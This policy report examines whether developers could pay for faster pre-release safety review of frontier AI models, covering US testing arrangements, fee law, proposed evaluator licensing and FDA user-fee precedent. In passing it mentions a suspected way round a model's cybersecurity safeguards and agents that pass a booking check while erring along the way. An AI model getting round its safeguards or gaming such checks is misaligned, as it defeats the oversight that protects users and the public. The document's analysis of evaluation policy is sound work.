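# Fee-based priority review of frontier AI models and its effect on safety testing

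## How frontier models are reviewed before release

Under fee-based priority review of frontier AI models, a developer would pay a government body or a publicly accredited private evaluator to do its pre-release testing of a new model sooner. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, though the exact definition varies by law or order. Paid priority is so far hypothetical, but the US government has had agreements to test unreleased models since 2024. The office that does most of this testing is small and developers bring out new models every few months, so a developer might want to pay to have its model tested sooner.

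### What a review consists of

In pre-deployment review, someone other than the developer tests a model for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards before release. The public version of a model has safeguards such as training that makes it refuse certain requests and separate filters that screen its inputs and outputs. An evaluator with access to only that version can test how well the safeguards work, but learns much less about what the model could do for someone who bypassed them. Developers therefore "frequently" also supply a version with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on 5 May 2026. Some of the testing can take place in classified environments, and specialists from other agencies take part through a task force on AI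 and national security.

The tests are grouped roughly by type of harm. In cyber tests, evaluators typically give the model a piece of software or a simulated network and see whether it finds a flaw and writes a working attack. Biological and chemical tests concern "uplift", the help a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows. One recent example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the US government's testing centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, experts wrote questions whose answers could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose, and Scale tested about 30 frontier models on them. The models answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about two-thirds. They also answered most of the questions they had identified as potentially dangerous. Evaluators can use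 the scores to compare models, but a score on written questions is far from proof that a novice could make a weapon.

DualChem also shows that part of the cost of a review comes from preparing the test questions. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, learning the test rather than the skill, so the questions have to stay secret. Experts must write them well before any particular model arrives and replace them if they leak, so a fee paid at submission cannot speed up that work.

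The third family concerns loss of control, or whether a model that carries out long tasks with little supervision stays within the limits its operators set. Methods here are the least settled. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act, even for a task as simple as booking a flight (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026). Earlier methods checked whether the agent had booked the right flight, but an agent can pass that check and still have made a serious mistake along the way. An evaluator will find the mistake only by going through every step the agent took, which is more work than marking an answer and takes longer as tasks get longer.

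After testing, the evaluators report to the government and to the developer, which may fix the problems they found before release. NIST has said its agreements are meant to produce voluntary product improvements and a clear understanding within government of what the models can do. The public may not see any of the findings. The US centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and members of Congress began asking why in August 2026, the Associated Press reported.

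### The US arrangement in December 2026

The testing centre is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of NIST in the Commerce Department. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026, and the US AI Safety Institute before that. It has voluntary agreements with five developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in 2024, and a spokesperson told Axios that these continue under updated terms (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. By 5 May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some before the model's release and some after. NIST did not break down that figure or say how long an evaluation takes or whether developers wait for one to begin.

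A second review track opened on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave a group of agencies 60 days to build a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". In the same period, they had to design a voluntary framework through which a developer could ask whether its model crosses the threshold and, if it does, give the government access for up to 30 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, and NIST has only a consulting role. A developer in a hurry could therefore be dealing with two bodies, each with its own staff and tests.

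Under the order, the reviewer may have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer shares it with "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, which may itself happen some time before public release. *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026) explains that 30 days is a maximum and that developers do not have to wait it out, so a company may release its model while evaluators are still testing it. The Federal Register text also rules out reading the section as authorising compulsory licensing or preclearance. Since the order does not legally require developers to obtain approval, there is no approval that a fee could speed up. Developers could still value faster testing, because Tech Times suggests that cooperation may win a company credibility with customers such as banks, hospitals and defence contractors,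 and a company that wants that credibility on launch day needs the testing done by then.

The framework was due on 1 August. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 4 August, in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, that the White House had finalised it. CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had still not published it, and no report of its publication was known as of 4 December. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether it includes a rule on the order in which models are reviewed, a commitment on timing or a fee.

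Criticism has so far focused on the threshold. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objected that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outsider in a position to catch errors. She proposed that federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and cleared technical staff, serve as third-party assessors, though she conceded that adding an assessor would take time and resources. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raised the more basic concern that a voluntary review leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the time allowed is too short to find the risks.

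Developers sometimes decline to submit models for review. The closest counterpart to CAISSI is Britain's AI Security Institute. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports in September that the institute would not get access to the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. A developer that can skip the review without legal penalty will weigh any fee for priority against the option of not submitting, which is free.

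CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget according to the Associated Press. Axios reported that Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, was pushed out in the spring after four days as director. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. In November the head of NIST was filling in as director, and officials had begun reporting informally to a White House office. OpenAI, whose models CAISSI tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

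The centre's review capacity, meaning how many models it can test to a given depth, depends on its staff, computing power and secure facilities. A budget of this size is consistent with a shortage of capacity, but it does not prove that there is a queue, and no published data show one.

The third element, alongside the agreements and the order, is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of controls and audits in the accord. In the first, internal controls monitor models during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. In the second, an internal team checks that those controls work. The other two are an outside auditor and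 oversight by the company's board.

The White House later set dates for these steps, after a meeting on 3 December between officials and SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies will form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date. The announcement gives the auditor's task as to "monitor model safety", which is broader than testing one model before release and may or may not include such tests. The reported commitments do not provide for public accreditation of the auditor. Each company will choose its own auditor, and the two can presumably agree on a timetable.

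### The suspension of Anthropic's newest models

An episode in June 2026 showed what a few weeks can mean to a developer, although it began after release. On 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive to suspend all access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, by any foreign national, including those inside the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to switch both models off for every customer to comply. Its other models stayed available.

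The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the order under export control law, which can also treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the country as a "deemed export". Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. The letter gave no specifics. Anthropic believed officials thought they had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities. The company considered the problem narrow. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 had certain safeguards lifted and was available only to a limited group of customers.

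Commerce eased the ban in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected government organisations. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that the models no longer needed an export licence. This ended what *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026) calls an 18-day standoff. By then Anthropic had committed to working with the government on protocols and standards for security assessments.

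A priority fee would not have shortened those 18 days, because Anthropic was negotiating with a department, not waiting in a queue. The episode came ten days after an executive order that disclaimed any compulsory licensing. The two are legally compatible, because the disclaimer limits only what the order itself authorises and Commerce kept its export powers. The episode gives developers a reason to want government testers to find a bypass before launch, when the company can still fix it quietly, and early enough to keep the launch date. It is uncertain how much protection an early review would give. The Federal Register text leaves every department's existing powers intact and creates no right that a company could enforce against the government, so a developer could go through the full 30 days and still receive a directive the week after.

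### Fees, levies and vouchers, and what priority would mean

Four kinds of payment are easily confused. A user fee is what a public body charges people who use its service, whatever the speed, such as the standard passport fee. A priority fee is an extra charge for an earlier start or finish. A levy is a compulsory contribution from a whole industry that buys the payer no particular service, so a company would owe it even in a year when it submitted no model. A voucher is a right to faster review that a public body grants as a reward for something else. In the best-known example, from US drug regulation, a company can earn a voucher by developing a treatment for a neglected disease and may then sell it to another company. The buyer pays for speed, but the money goes to the seller rather than the regulator.

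"Paid priority" here means any arrangement in which a developer can pay a fee to be reviewed sooner. No government body or accredited evaluator is known to offer this for frontier AI models, and no formal proposal for it is known. Executive Order 14409 contains no fee. Agencies are to carry it out with money Congress has already appropriated, which the Congressional Research Service observed leaves the funding of several tasks unclear. The finding that no one offers paid priority is limited because the framework under the order has not been published and contracts between developers and private evaluators are usually confidential. A company could already be paying an evaluator extra for early delivery without anyone outside knowing. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would create federally licensed evaluators called independent verification organisations.

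Nobody has drawn up a scheme, so what the fee would buy is also undecided. There are at least three possibilities, with different consequences. In a hypothetical example, one team needs 30 days to review each model, and developers A, B and C each submit one on the same day, in that order. The team finishes A's model on day 30, B's on day 60 and C's on day 90.

C might pay for an earlier place in the queue. The team then takes C's model first and finishes testing it on day 30, while A moves to day 60 and B to day 90. Every model still gets 30 days of testing. Under the executive order, this would amount to opening C's review window earlier.

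Or C might pay for a shorter deadline, say 15 days from the start of testing. With the same staff and equipment, the team could meet it only by working longer hours, finding a quicker method or leaving out part of the testing. The order sets 30 days as a maximum, so its text would allow a 15-day review.

The remaining possibility is that C's fee pays for additional reviewers. A second team finishes testing C's model on day 30, and A and B keep their original dates. This is the most attractive option, but it only works if the agency has a second team. Few people can test a frontier model for cyber or biological risks, and some of the work requires security clearances and secure rooms. If the fee arrives with the model in March, the agency won't have a new cleared specialist by April. It could hire ahead of demand, but it would then need to know, a year or more in advance, roughly how much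 developers were going to pay.

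## Whether a government or an accredited evaluator could charge for speed

A fee can pay for extra reviewers only if the agency that collects it may also spend it. US law treats collecting and spending as separate powers. Most federal agencies can already charge a company for a service, but the money normally goes to the Treasury. Private evaluators keep what they earn, and most of the rules that might stop them from charging for faster reviews are in bills that Congress has not passed.

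### The power to charge

Section 9701 of Title 31 of the U.S. Code allows the head of an agency to set a charge, by regulation, for a service the agency provides. The charge must be fair and based on the cost to the government, the value to the recipient, the public interest and other relevant facts. Congress passed the original law in 1951 and wanted fees to cover the cost of such services as far as possible. The section does not mention faster service, so an agency would have to justify a priority fee on these general terms. If a more specific law forbids a charge or fixes how to calculate it, that law prevails.

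The Supreme Court narrowed the statute in two 1974 decisions. In *National Cable Television Association v. United States*, it held that an agency may charge a company for the value it receives but not for benefits to the public, since that would come close to a tax. In *Federal Power Commission v. New England Power*, it rejected yearly assessments on a whole industry. The Commerce Department could therefore use section 9701 to charge one developer for work on one model, but it would need new legislation to impose a levy on all developers. Interest in fees grew in the same decades, as the courts worked through such questions and concern about the federal debt rose, according to the *Draft Report on User Fees* (2023) written for ACUS, the federal body that studies administrative procedure.

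The Office of Management and Budget's *Circular No. A-25 Revised* (2017) gives agencies detailed instructions on charging fees. Under the circular, an agency should charge an identifiable recipient for "special benefits" beyond those the general public receives. One example is a customs inspection after regular hours, which an importer requests for its own convenience and other importers do not regularly get. Charging for such an inspection is close to charging a priority fee. If CAISI's staff worked through a weekend so that one developer could launch on Monday, the department could justify a charge on the same grounds.

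The department might find it easier to defend a charge for speed than a charge for the review itself. Under the circular, an agency should not charge when the beneficiary is hard to identify and the service mainly benefits the public at large, but it should recover the full cost when the public's benefit is merely incidental to the recipient's. Lawyers could argue either way about a standard review, because officials test frontier models largely to protect the public, but the developer also gets a list of faults to fix. An earlier review, however, mostly benefits the developer.

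The size of the fee is another difficulty. The circular sets the charge at full cost when an agency acts as a sovereign, which presumably includes testing for national security. Full cost includes salaries, overheads, equipment, management, research and the setting of standards, so the fee could cover part of the work of writing secret test questions. It would not cover the losses of developers whose reviews are delayed, because those are not costs to the government. In the earlier example of developers A, B and C, the team spends almost nothing extra when it moves C's model from third place to first, but A and B each wait another 30 days. A fee at full cost would be so low that all three developers would probably pay it, and the agency would still have to decide whom to review first.

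An auction could set the order of reviews. The circular permits market prices, including competitive bids, when the government acts like a business, such as when it leases out office space. It defines a market price as one that leaves neither a shortage nor a surplus. Commerce could argue that voluntary testing is a business-like service, but that argument fits poorly with the tests' national security purpose. Full-cost pricing is much better suited to a fee for additional reviewers, because the agency can add up the cost of a second team's salaries and equipment.

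### Who keeps the money

Section 3302 of the same title, the U.S. Code's *Custodians of money* (2022), requires an official who receives money for the government to deposit it in the Treasury "without deduction for any charge or claim". An agency can keep its fees only where another statute allows it. The 1951 fee law repeated the deposit rule for user fees, but Congress removed the repetition when it reorganised the title in 1982 because section 3302 made it unnecessary.

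The Coast Guard, for example, sets its fees under section 9701, but its *User fees* provision in the U.S. Code requires the receipts to go to the Treasury's general fund. The government's accounts credit the receipts to Coast Guard activities, but this does not give the service the right to spend them.

The same would happen to a priority fee at CAISSI. Suppose ten developers each paid $500,000 in a year. The Treasury would have $5 million more, and CAISSI would still have its $10 million appropriation. It would now owe ten fast reviews, with the same staff and computing power. It could deliver them by making other developers wait or by testing less, but it could not use the fees to hire anyone. Congress might respond to the receipts by raising the centre's budget, but it would not have to, and the increase would come at least one budget cycle late.

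Congress can pass a statute letting an agency keep its fees, as it did for drug review. Under the Office of Management and Budget's circular, an agency may ask for this when a service is supposed to support itself. Congress would normally still limit how much of the money the agency could spend each year. The circular allows an exception where demand is irregular or unpredictable, such as for a fee that covers inspectors' overtime. Model releases are also irregular, and keeping the fees would help an agency little if it had to wait for an annual appropriation to spend them. Anything the agency collected above full cost would still go to the Treasury.

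### NIST's own powers

NIST may already have the legal authority for part of this. The law that established the institute directs the Commerce Secretary to charge for services NIST performs for outside firms, such as calibrating their instruments, unless waiving the fee would better serve the government. The money can reimburse the account that paid for the work. CAISI could use a fee to cover its costs directly if a model evaluation counts as such a service, but it is uncertain whether it does. A firm that sends in an instrument for calibration is plainly a customer, whereas the government has its own reasons for wanting to know whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

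Federal laboratories can also accept money from companies under cooperative research and development agreements, which Congress authorised in 1986. A laboratory may keep and use a partner's funds, staff, services and equipment for joint research that fits its mission. A developer could therefore pay for computing power or specialists to work on tests of its next model. But the statute covers research, and an agreement that only exchanged money for an earlier testing date would be hard to describe as research. The law also requires laboratories to give special consideration to small businesses when choosing partners. No payment under CAISI's agreements with developers is publicly known.

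The centre has a secure legal basis for testing models that developers submit willingly. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, argued that the president lacks clear authority to compel a review, even under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial preparedness that President Biden had used to require reports of AI test results. They concluded that voluntary testing two or three weeks before release needs no new legislation. By the same reasoning, the government would struggle to make a developer pay for a review.

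### Two federal programmes that charge for reviews

NIST already runs a programme with paying applicants, accredited private laboratories and a queue. The Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which it operates with Canada's cyber security centre, checks the components that encrypt data in software and hardware. US agencies that use encryption to protect sensitive information must use validated modules, so a vendor without a certificate loses federal customers. The vendor pays an accredited laboratory to test the module, and the laboratory sends its report to NIST. NIST charges a separate fee to recover its costs, then examines the report before issuing a certificate. The fee depends on the module's security level and is higher when a report needs extra work.

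Despite both payments, vendors have sometimes waited more than a year for NIST to finish its part. In 2024, NIST began issuing interim certificates with a shorter life to reduce the backlog. Laboratories can hire as demand grows, but a small group of government reviewers still has to check every report. The same bottleneck could form in AI if private evaluators did the tests and CAISI had to check each report. A developer might then pay an evaluator for an express test and still have to wait for the government's review.

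The federal government also openly sells faster environmental reviews. In July 2025 Congress added a section to the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to study a project's environmental effects before they approve it. A project's sponsor may now pay 125% of the expected cost of the study, and the agency must then finish a shorter environmental assessment within 180 days or a full impact statement within a year, half the usual limits of one and two years. The sponsor can instead prepare the document itself and pay 125% of the agency's cost of supervising it.

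Congress thus offered a shorter deadline for a fee above cost. The provision does not appear to give the money to the agency that does the work, so that agency has a tighter schedule and no assurance of more staff. The comparison with AI is closest on the legal side, since the provision confirms that Congress can create a priority fee with a few paragraphs of text. The comparison is weaker on incentives, because an AI developer can release its model without CAISI's review, whereas a pipeline company cannot build without its environmental review.

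### Evaluators under the FRONTIER Act

Private evaluators do not need permission from Congress to charge for their work, so the legal question is what a licence would forbid. The fullest answer is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill in July, and Representative Lori Trahan also sponsors it. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license independent verification organisations (IVOs). An earlier discussion draft would have had CAISI run the licensing regime, according to LawAI, a think tank.

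The duties rise with the size of the developer. The bill measures size by revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, and counts affiliated companies together.

| Developer | Threshold | Main outside review |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | None required |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework |
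| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | The yearly audit, plus ongoing assessment by an IVO |

The Under Secretary could raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them. A developer would need an IVO only if it met both the revenue and the spending thresholds, so a company that had spent $15 billion on AI but had $1 billion in revenue would not need one.

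An IVO would assess a developer's safety framework and governance, and how the developer monitors risks and deals with those it finds. It would report at least every six months, and more often if it judged that necessary or the regulations required it. A developer would not have to wait for a report before releasing a model, but by the day of release it must publish its own account of the model, including how far it used a third party to assess it. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment after a significant change to a model. A developer might pay for speed to have an outside assessment ready for launch or to satisfy the Under Secretary sooner.

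The duty to hire an IVO could also create demand for speed. A company that grows into the top tier would have to retain one within 90 days or within a year of the first suitable IVO receiving its licence, whichever was later. A violation could cost up to $1 million a day. If few IVOs had room for another client, one of them could charge a high price for its next opening. The bill's drafters evidently saw a risk of shortage, because the bill would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on the number of licensed IVOs, their capacity to meet demand and the barriers to entering the market.

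The bill would require large developers to pay a registration fee sufficient to cover the cost of running the register. It names no account for that money, so by default it would go to the Treasury, and in any case it would not fund testing. A developer may pay the auditor for its yearly audit, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results, and neither company may have a financial interest in the other. The section on IVOs sets deadlines for their reports and follow-up opinions, such as seven days to judge a developer's planned fixes, but it has no rule on what an IVO may charge or how soon it must assess a new model.

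The Under Secretary would have to fill part of that gap by issuing rules within 180 days of enactment. These would cover conflicts of interest, including reports on each IVO's sources of funding, and the minimum content of an assessment. The rules could ban or cap a speed premium, or require an IVO to offer it to every client. To get a licence, an applicant would also have to submit a plan of its methods and tests, and the Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if the IVO departed from the plan in a way that materially impaired its work. An IVO could sell an earlier start, or bring in a specialist subcontractor to finish sooner, with little legal risk, but it could lose its licence if it sold a shorter set of tests that its plan did not provide for.

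### Anthropic's draft and the state laws

Anthropic circulated a competing draft bill to members of Congress in autumn 2026. Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relayed Politico's account. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the outcome.

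A flat charge for faster work would satisfy that condition, because the developer owes it whatever the evaluator finds. A bonus for meeting a launch date is less clear. An evaluator who finds something alarming in the last week may need another two weeks to investigate, and would lose the bonus by taking them. A clean result would therefore make the bonus easier to earn, even though the contract would mention only the date. A regulator could clarify the point with a rule, but Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reported that the draft would never allow Commerce to set standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves without a licence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI warned that auditors would then compete to offer the "least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". They could just as easily compete on delivery time, and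 the department would have no licence to withdraw if one cut corners.

In comments that thezvi reproduced in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Bullock did find improvements in the draft, noting that it would keep auditors employed on a continuing basis and give them better access to information. An evaluator who already works with a developer's systems does not have to start from nothing when a new model arrives, so the developer has less reason to pay for priority.

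The size thresholds also differ. Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework, on which the draft builds, would cover developers of very large models if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains. The framework would therefore cover a developer with a large enough research budget and almost no sales. The FRONTIER Act would not place that developer even in its middle tier unless it had earned more than $50 million over three years.

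*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 20 October that Anthropic would revise the draft. In a statement that thezvi reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, wrote that the company planned proposals on requirements for evaluators and was considering how to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which a developer picks the evaluator that suits it best. Licensing or standards for evaluators would also bring the draft closer to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which called on governments and industry to set such standards and ensure evaluators had funding.

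Both federal proposals would displace state rules on outside evaluation. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act lists Illinois's SB 315, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the frontier-safety laws the bill is meant to preempt. Until a federal law passes, states can set their own conditions for evaluators, including on fees.

Two California bills from 2025 took different approaches to recognising private evaluators. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would have helped developers defend themselves in some lawsuits, so a company about to launch a model would have had a financial reason to want it early. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and pay a fee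 to fund the register, separate from what they charge clients.

States could also increase the demand for evaluators. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that a proposal in the Massachusetts senate would require developers to hire them every four months. The FRONTIER Act's requirement is at least every six months. Anthropic supported the proposal's AI provisions, while OpenAI and Google opposed them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the most demanding had failed and that those that became law mostly followed existing industry practice.

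### What accreditation standards would allow

Whichever body recognises evaluators could borrow its rules from existing accreditation standards. Under ISO/IEC 17065, the main international standard for organisations that certify products, a certifier must not let commercial or financial pressure compromise its impartiality. It must keep checking for risks to that impartiality, including risks from its own income. It must also offer its services to every applicant whose product falls within its field, and it may not impose undue financial conditions or make access depend on the applicant's size or membership of a group.

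Clients ordinarily pay certifiers, so charging a fee does not in itself break the standard. An express service could probably comply if the certifier published the price, offered the service to everyone and applied the same tests and decision criteria. A private arrangement that reserved all the early places for one large developer would be hard to reconcile with equal access. It is unclear whether a certifier could charge a published price of, say, $5 million, which would be open to every applicant but which only a few could afford. An accreditation body would have to decide whether that was an "undue" condition, and would probably consider what the faster service cost to provide and how long the standard service took. The price would do little harm if standard clients waited two weeks, but if they waited a year, developers would in effect have to pay it to get access to certification.

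ISO/IEC 17065 would apply only to evaluators that certify models or developers. A laboratory that reports test results without issuing a certificate would more naturally fall under ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories. Neither standard appears in the licensing provisions of the FRONTIER Act, so an IVO would not have to follow either one unless the Under Secretary adopted it by regulation.

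### A contract, a rule or a new law

A developer and a private evaluator need only a contract to arrange an express review today. Such terms are likely to appear, for example, in contracts with the outside auditors that companies promised to hire under the White House accord. A regulator could restrict these contracts through license conditions once it had a licensing scheme.

Commerce could introduce a priority fee at CAISI by regulation under section 9701, without Congress. It would have to define the service, calculate the cost and explain why the benefit goes to the developer, and the circular calls for a review of the charge every two years. Under the Treasury rule, however, the fee would go to the Treasury rather than fund the evaluations. Before choosing this route, the department would do better to find out whether NIST's own charging power covers model evaluations, because a fee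 under that power could pay for the work.

Only Congress can give CAISSI a clear right to keep priority fees, impose a levy on the industry, or make an early review legally binding on the agency. The Office of Management and Budget advises that such a bill describe the services in general terms, require payment in advance, name the account that receives the money, and leave the exact price to regulation. Any AI bill had poor prospects in late 2026. Congress had not passed a federal AI law, and in September Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, cited sources who thought only one proposal had a chance of passing before 2027, a bill that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were still preparing.

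## The positions on paid priority

No person or organisation appears to have campaigned for or against paid priority for frontier models. People have argued about related questions, such as who should pay for AI testing and whether drug companies should fund the agency that judges their products. Applied to frontier models, their arguments support three positions: selling priority, refusing to sell it, or charging every developer and letting the reviewer decide which model to test first.

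### The case for selling priority

Supporters of a priority fee could point to CAISSI's budget, which stayed at $10 million a year from fiscal 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Representative Obernolte's bill to write the centre into law, H.R. 9363, would provide $20 million a year. At a House hearing in July 2026, Obernolte said the centre really needed "closer to $100 million a year". He had offered an amendment for that amount in committee but withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need.

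Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, agreed at the hearing that the centre would benefit from more money. He said the experts it wants to hire could easily earn more in the private sector. Neither he nor Obernolte suggested a fee. But Obernolte's bill would provide only a fifth of what he thinks the centre needs, and a fee is one of the few other ways to pay for reviewers. Developers can afford one, and those with a launch date have a reason to pay it. The case for a fee would weaken if Congress gave the centre more money, which is possible. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the committee, said she would have supported the $100 million amendment.

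A published price might also be fairer than private access, because a company without friends in government could at least pay it. Without a published price, a developer with good political contacts can try to get its model tested early by asking the right person. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the June decision to block Anthropic's newest models as the outcome of a struggle among people with influence over the president, including cabinet members, the White House chief of staff and several business leaders. The testing centre had apparently examined the model days earlier, with little effect on the decision. None of this is evidence that a developer has used its contacts to get an earlier test, but no public rule sets the order of testing, so outsiders could not tell if one had.

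Large companies may also be able to buy priority from private evaluators by paying them a retainer, which presumably keeps some of the evaluator's time free for that client. In a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, the newsletter Amuse on X warned that a company with $5 billion in revenue can keep a scarce evaluator on retainer, while a laboratory of 12 engineers cannot. The newsletter wanted Congress to require published waiting times and to consider letting developers carry valid results from one evaluator to another. A supporter of paid priority could add a price list, which the newsletter did not propose, so that the small laboratory would know what the large company pays.

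Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, comes closest to a market solution. It welcomed the FRONTIER Act because the bill's licensed evaluators would compete with one another. Fathom does not argue for paid priority, but competing evaluators would probably charge extra for faster delivery. That premium would fall as more evaluators entered the market, and would last longest for work that few newcomers can do, such as tests that require security clearances.

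### The drug fees of 1992

The best evidence that fees can speed up reviews comes from US drug regulation. Until 1992 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) funded its reviews of new drugs from general tax revenue, and a large backlog of applications built up. Delay had been a recognised problem since the mid-1970s. Olson (2002) explained that scholars attributed part of the delay to excessive caution, because the agency did not want to approve a drug that later caused a tragedy. The public can identify the victims of such a drug much more easily than patients who died waiting for a useful one.

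Congress responded with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. The Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2002) describes the terms. Drug companies would pay a fee with each application and yearly fees for each factory and each product. The FDA could keep the money but spend it only on reviewing drugs for human use. In return, it committed to time limits it had worked out with the industry.

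The companies did not want their fees to replace tax money, so the law set two conditions. Congress had to keep the FDA's total appropriation at or above an earlier level, adjusted for inflation. The FDA also had to keep spending at least as much of that appropriation on drug review as it had before. If either condition was not met, the agency lost the right to collect or spend the fees.

The time limits became stricter when Congress renewed the act in 1997. By fiscal 2002 the FDA was to act on 90% of standard applications within 10 months and 90% of priority applications within six. The limits had no legal force. But the fees expire every five years, and Congress has linked their renewal to the FDA's record of meeting the deadlines, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The current fees expire on 30 September 2027. *FDA User Fee Act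 Reauthorization* (Brossi, Werner and colleagues, 2026) describes the renewal as legislation that Congress and the industry both consider "must pass", because the agency depends on the money.

Review times fell sharply in the first decade. The figures below come from *Food and Drug Administration* (2002), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office.

| | 1993 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff reviewing drugs and biological products | about 1,300 | about 2,300 |
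| Share of review spending that fees covered | 7% | nearly 50% |
| Median approval time, standard drugs | 27 months | 14 months |
| Median approval time, priority drugs | 21 months | 6 months |

The improvement was uneven. For standard drugs with an active ingredient new to the US market, the median time fell to about 13 months in 1998 but rose again to about 20 months by 2000. One reason was that more applications needed several rounds of review. The FDA approved 54% of standard applications in the first round in 1998, but only 37% in 2001. The agency could meet its deadline without approving the drug, by sending the company a letter that listed unresolved problems. The company then replied and a new round began. Similarly, a developer that paid for a 15-day model review might receive a list of things the evaluators still wanted to investigate on day 15.

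GAO found that the number of FDA staff working on everything except drug and biological review fell from 7,736 to 6,571 between 1992 and 2000. Officials said this happened because Congress had not provided money for pay rises and because the agency overspent on drug review to be sure of meeting the condition on its own spending. The Congressional Research Service reported that reviews of generic drugs became slower than they had been before 1992. A similar condition on AI fees could lead CAISSI to protect its paid reviews by cutting work that fees don't fund, such as writing new test questions.

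It is also uncertain how much credit the fees deserve. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 drug applications from 1977 to 2000 and found that reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 people the FDA added to its staff. The amount of funding appeared to matter much more than its source. The trade publication Outsourcing-Pharma covered the study under a blunter headline, *PDUFA "has no impact on approval times"* (2003). The two accounts are compatible if the fees helped only by paying for reviewers, which tax money could have done equally well. For AI, the study supports hiring more evaluators, and a fee is better than an appropriation only if Congress will not provide the money. The 3.3-month figure cannot be applied to CAISSI, which has a small staff and much shorter reviews.

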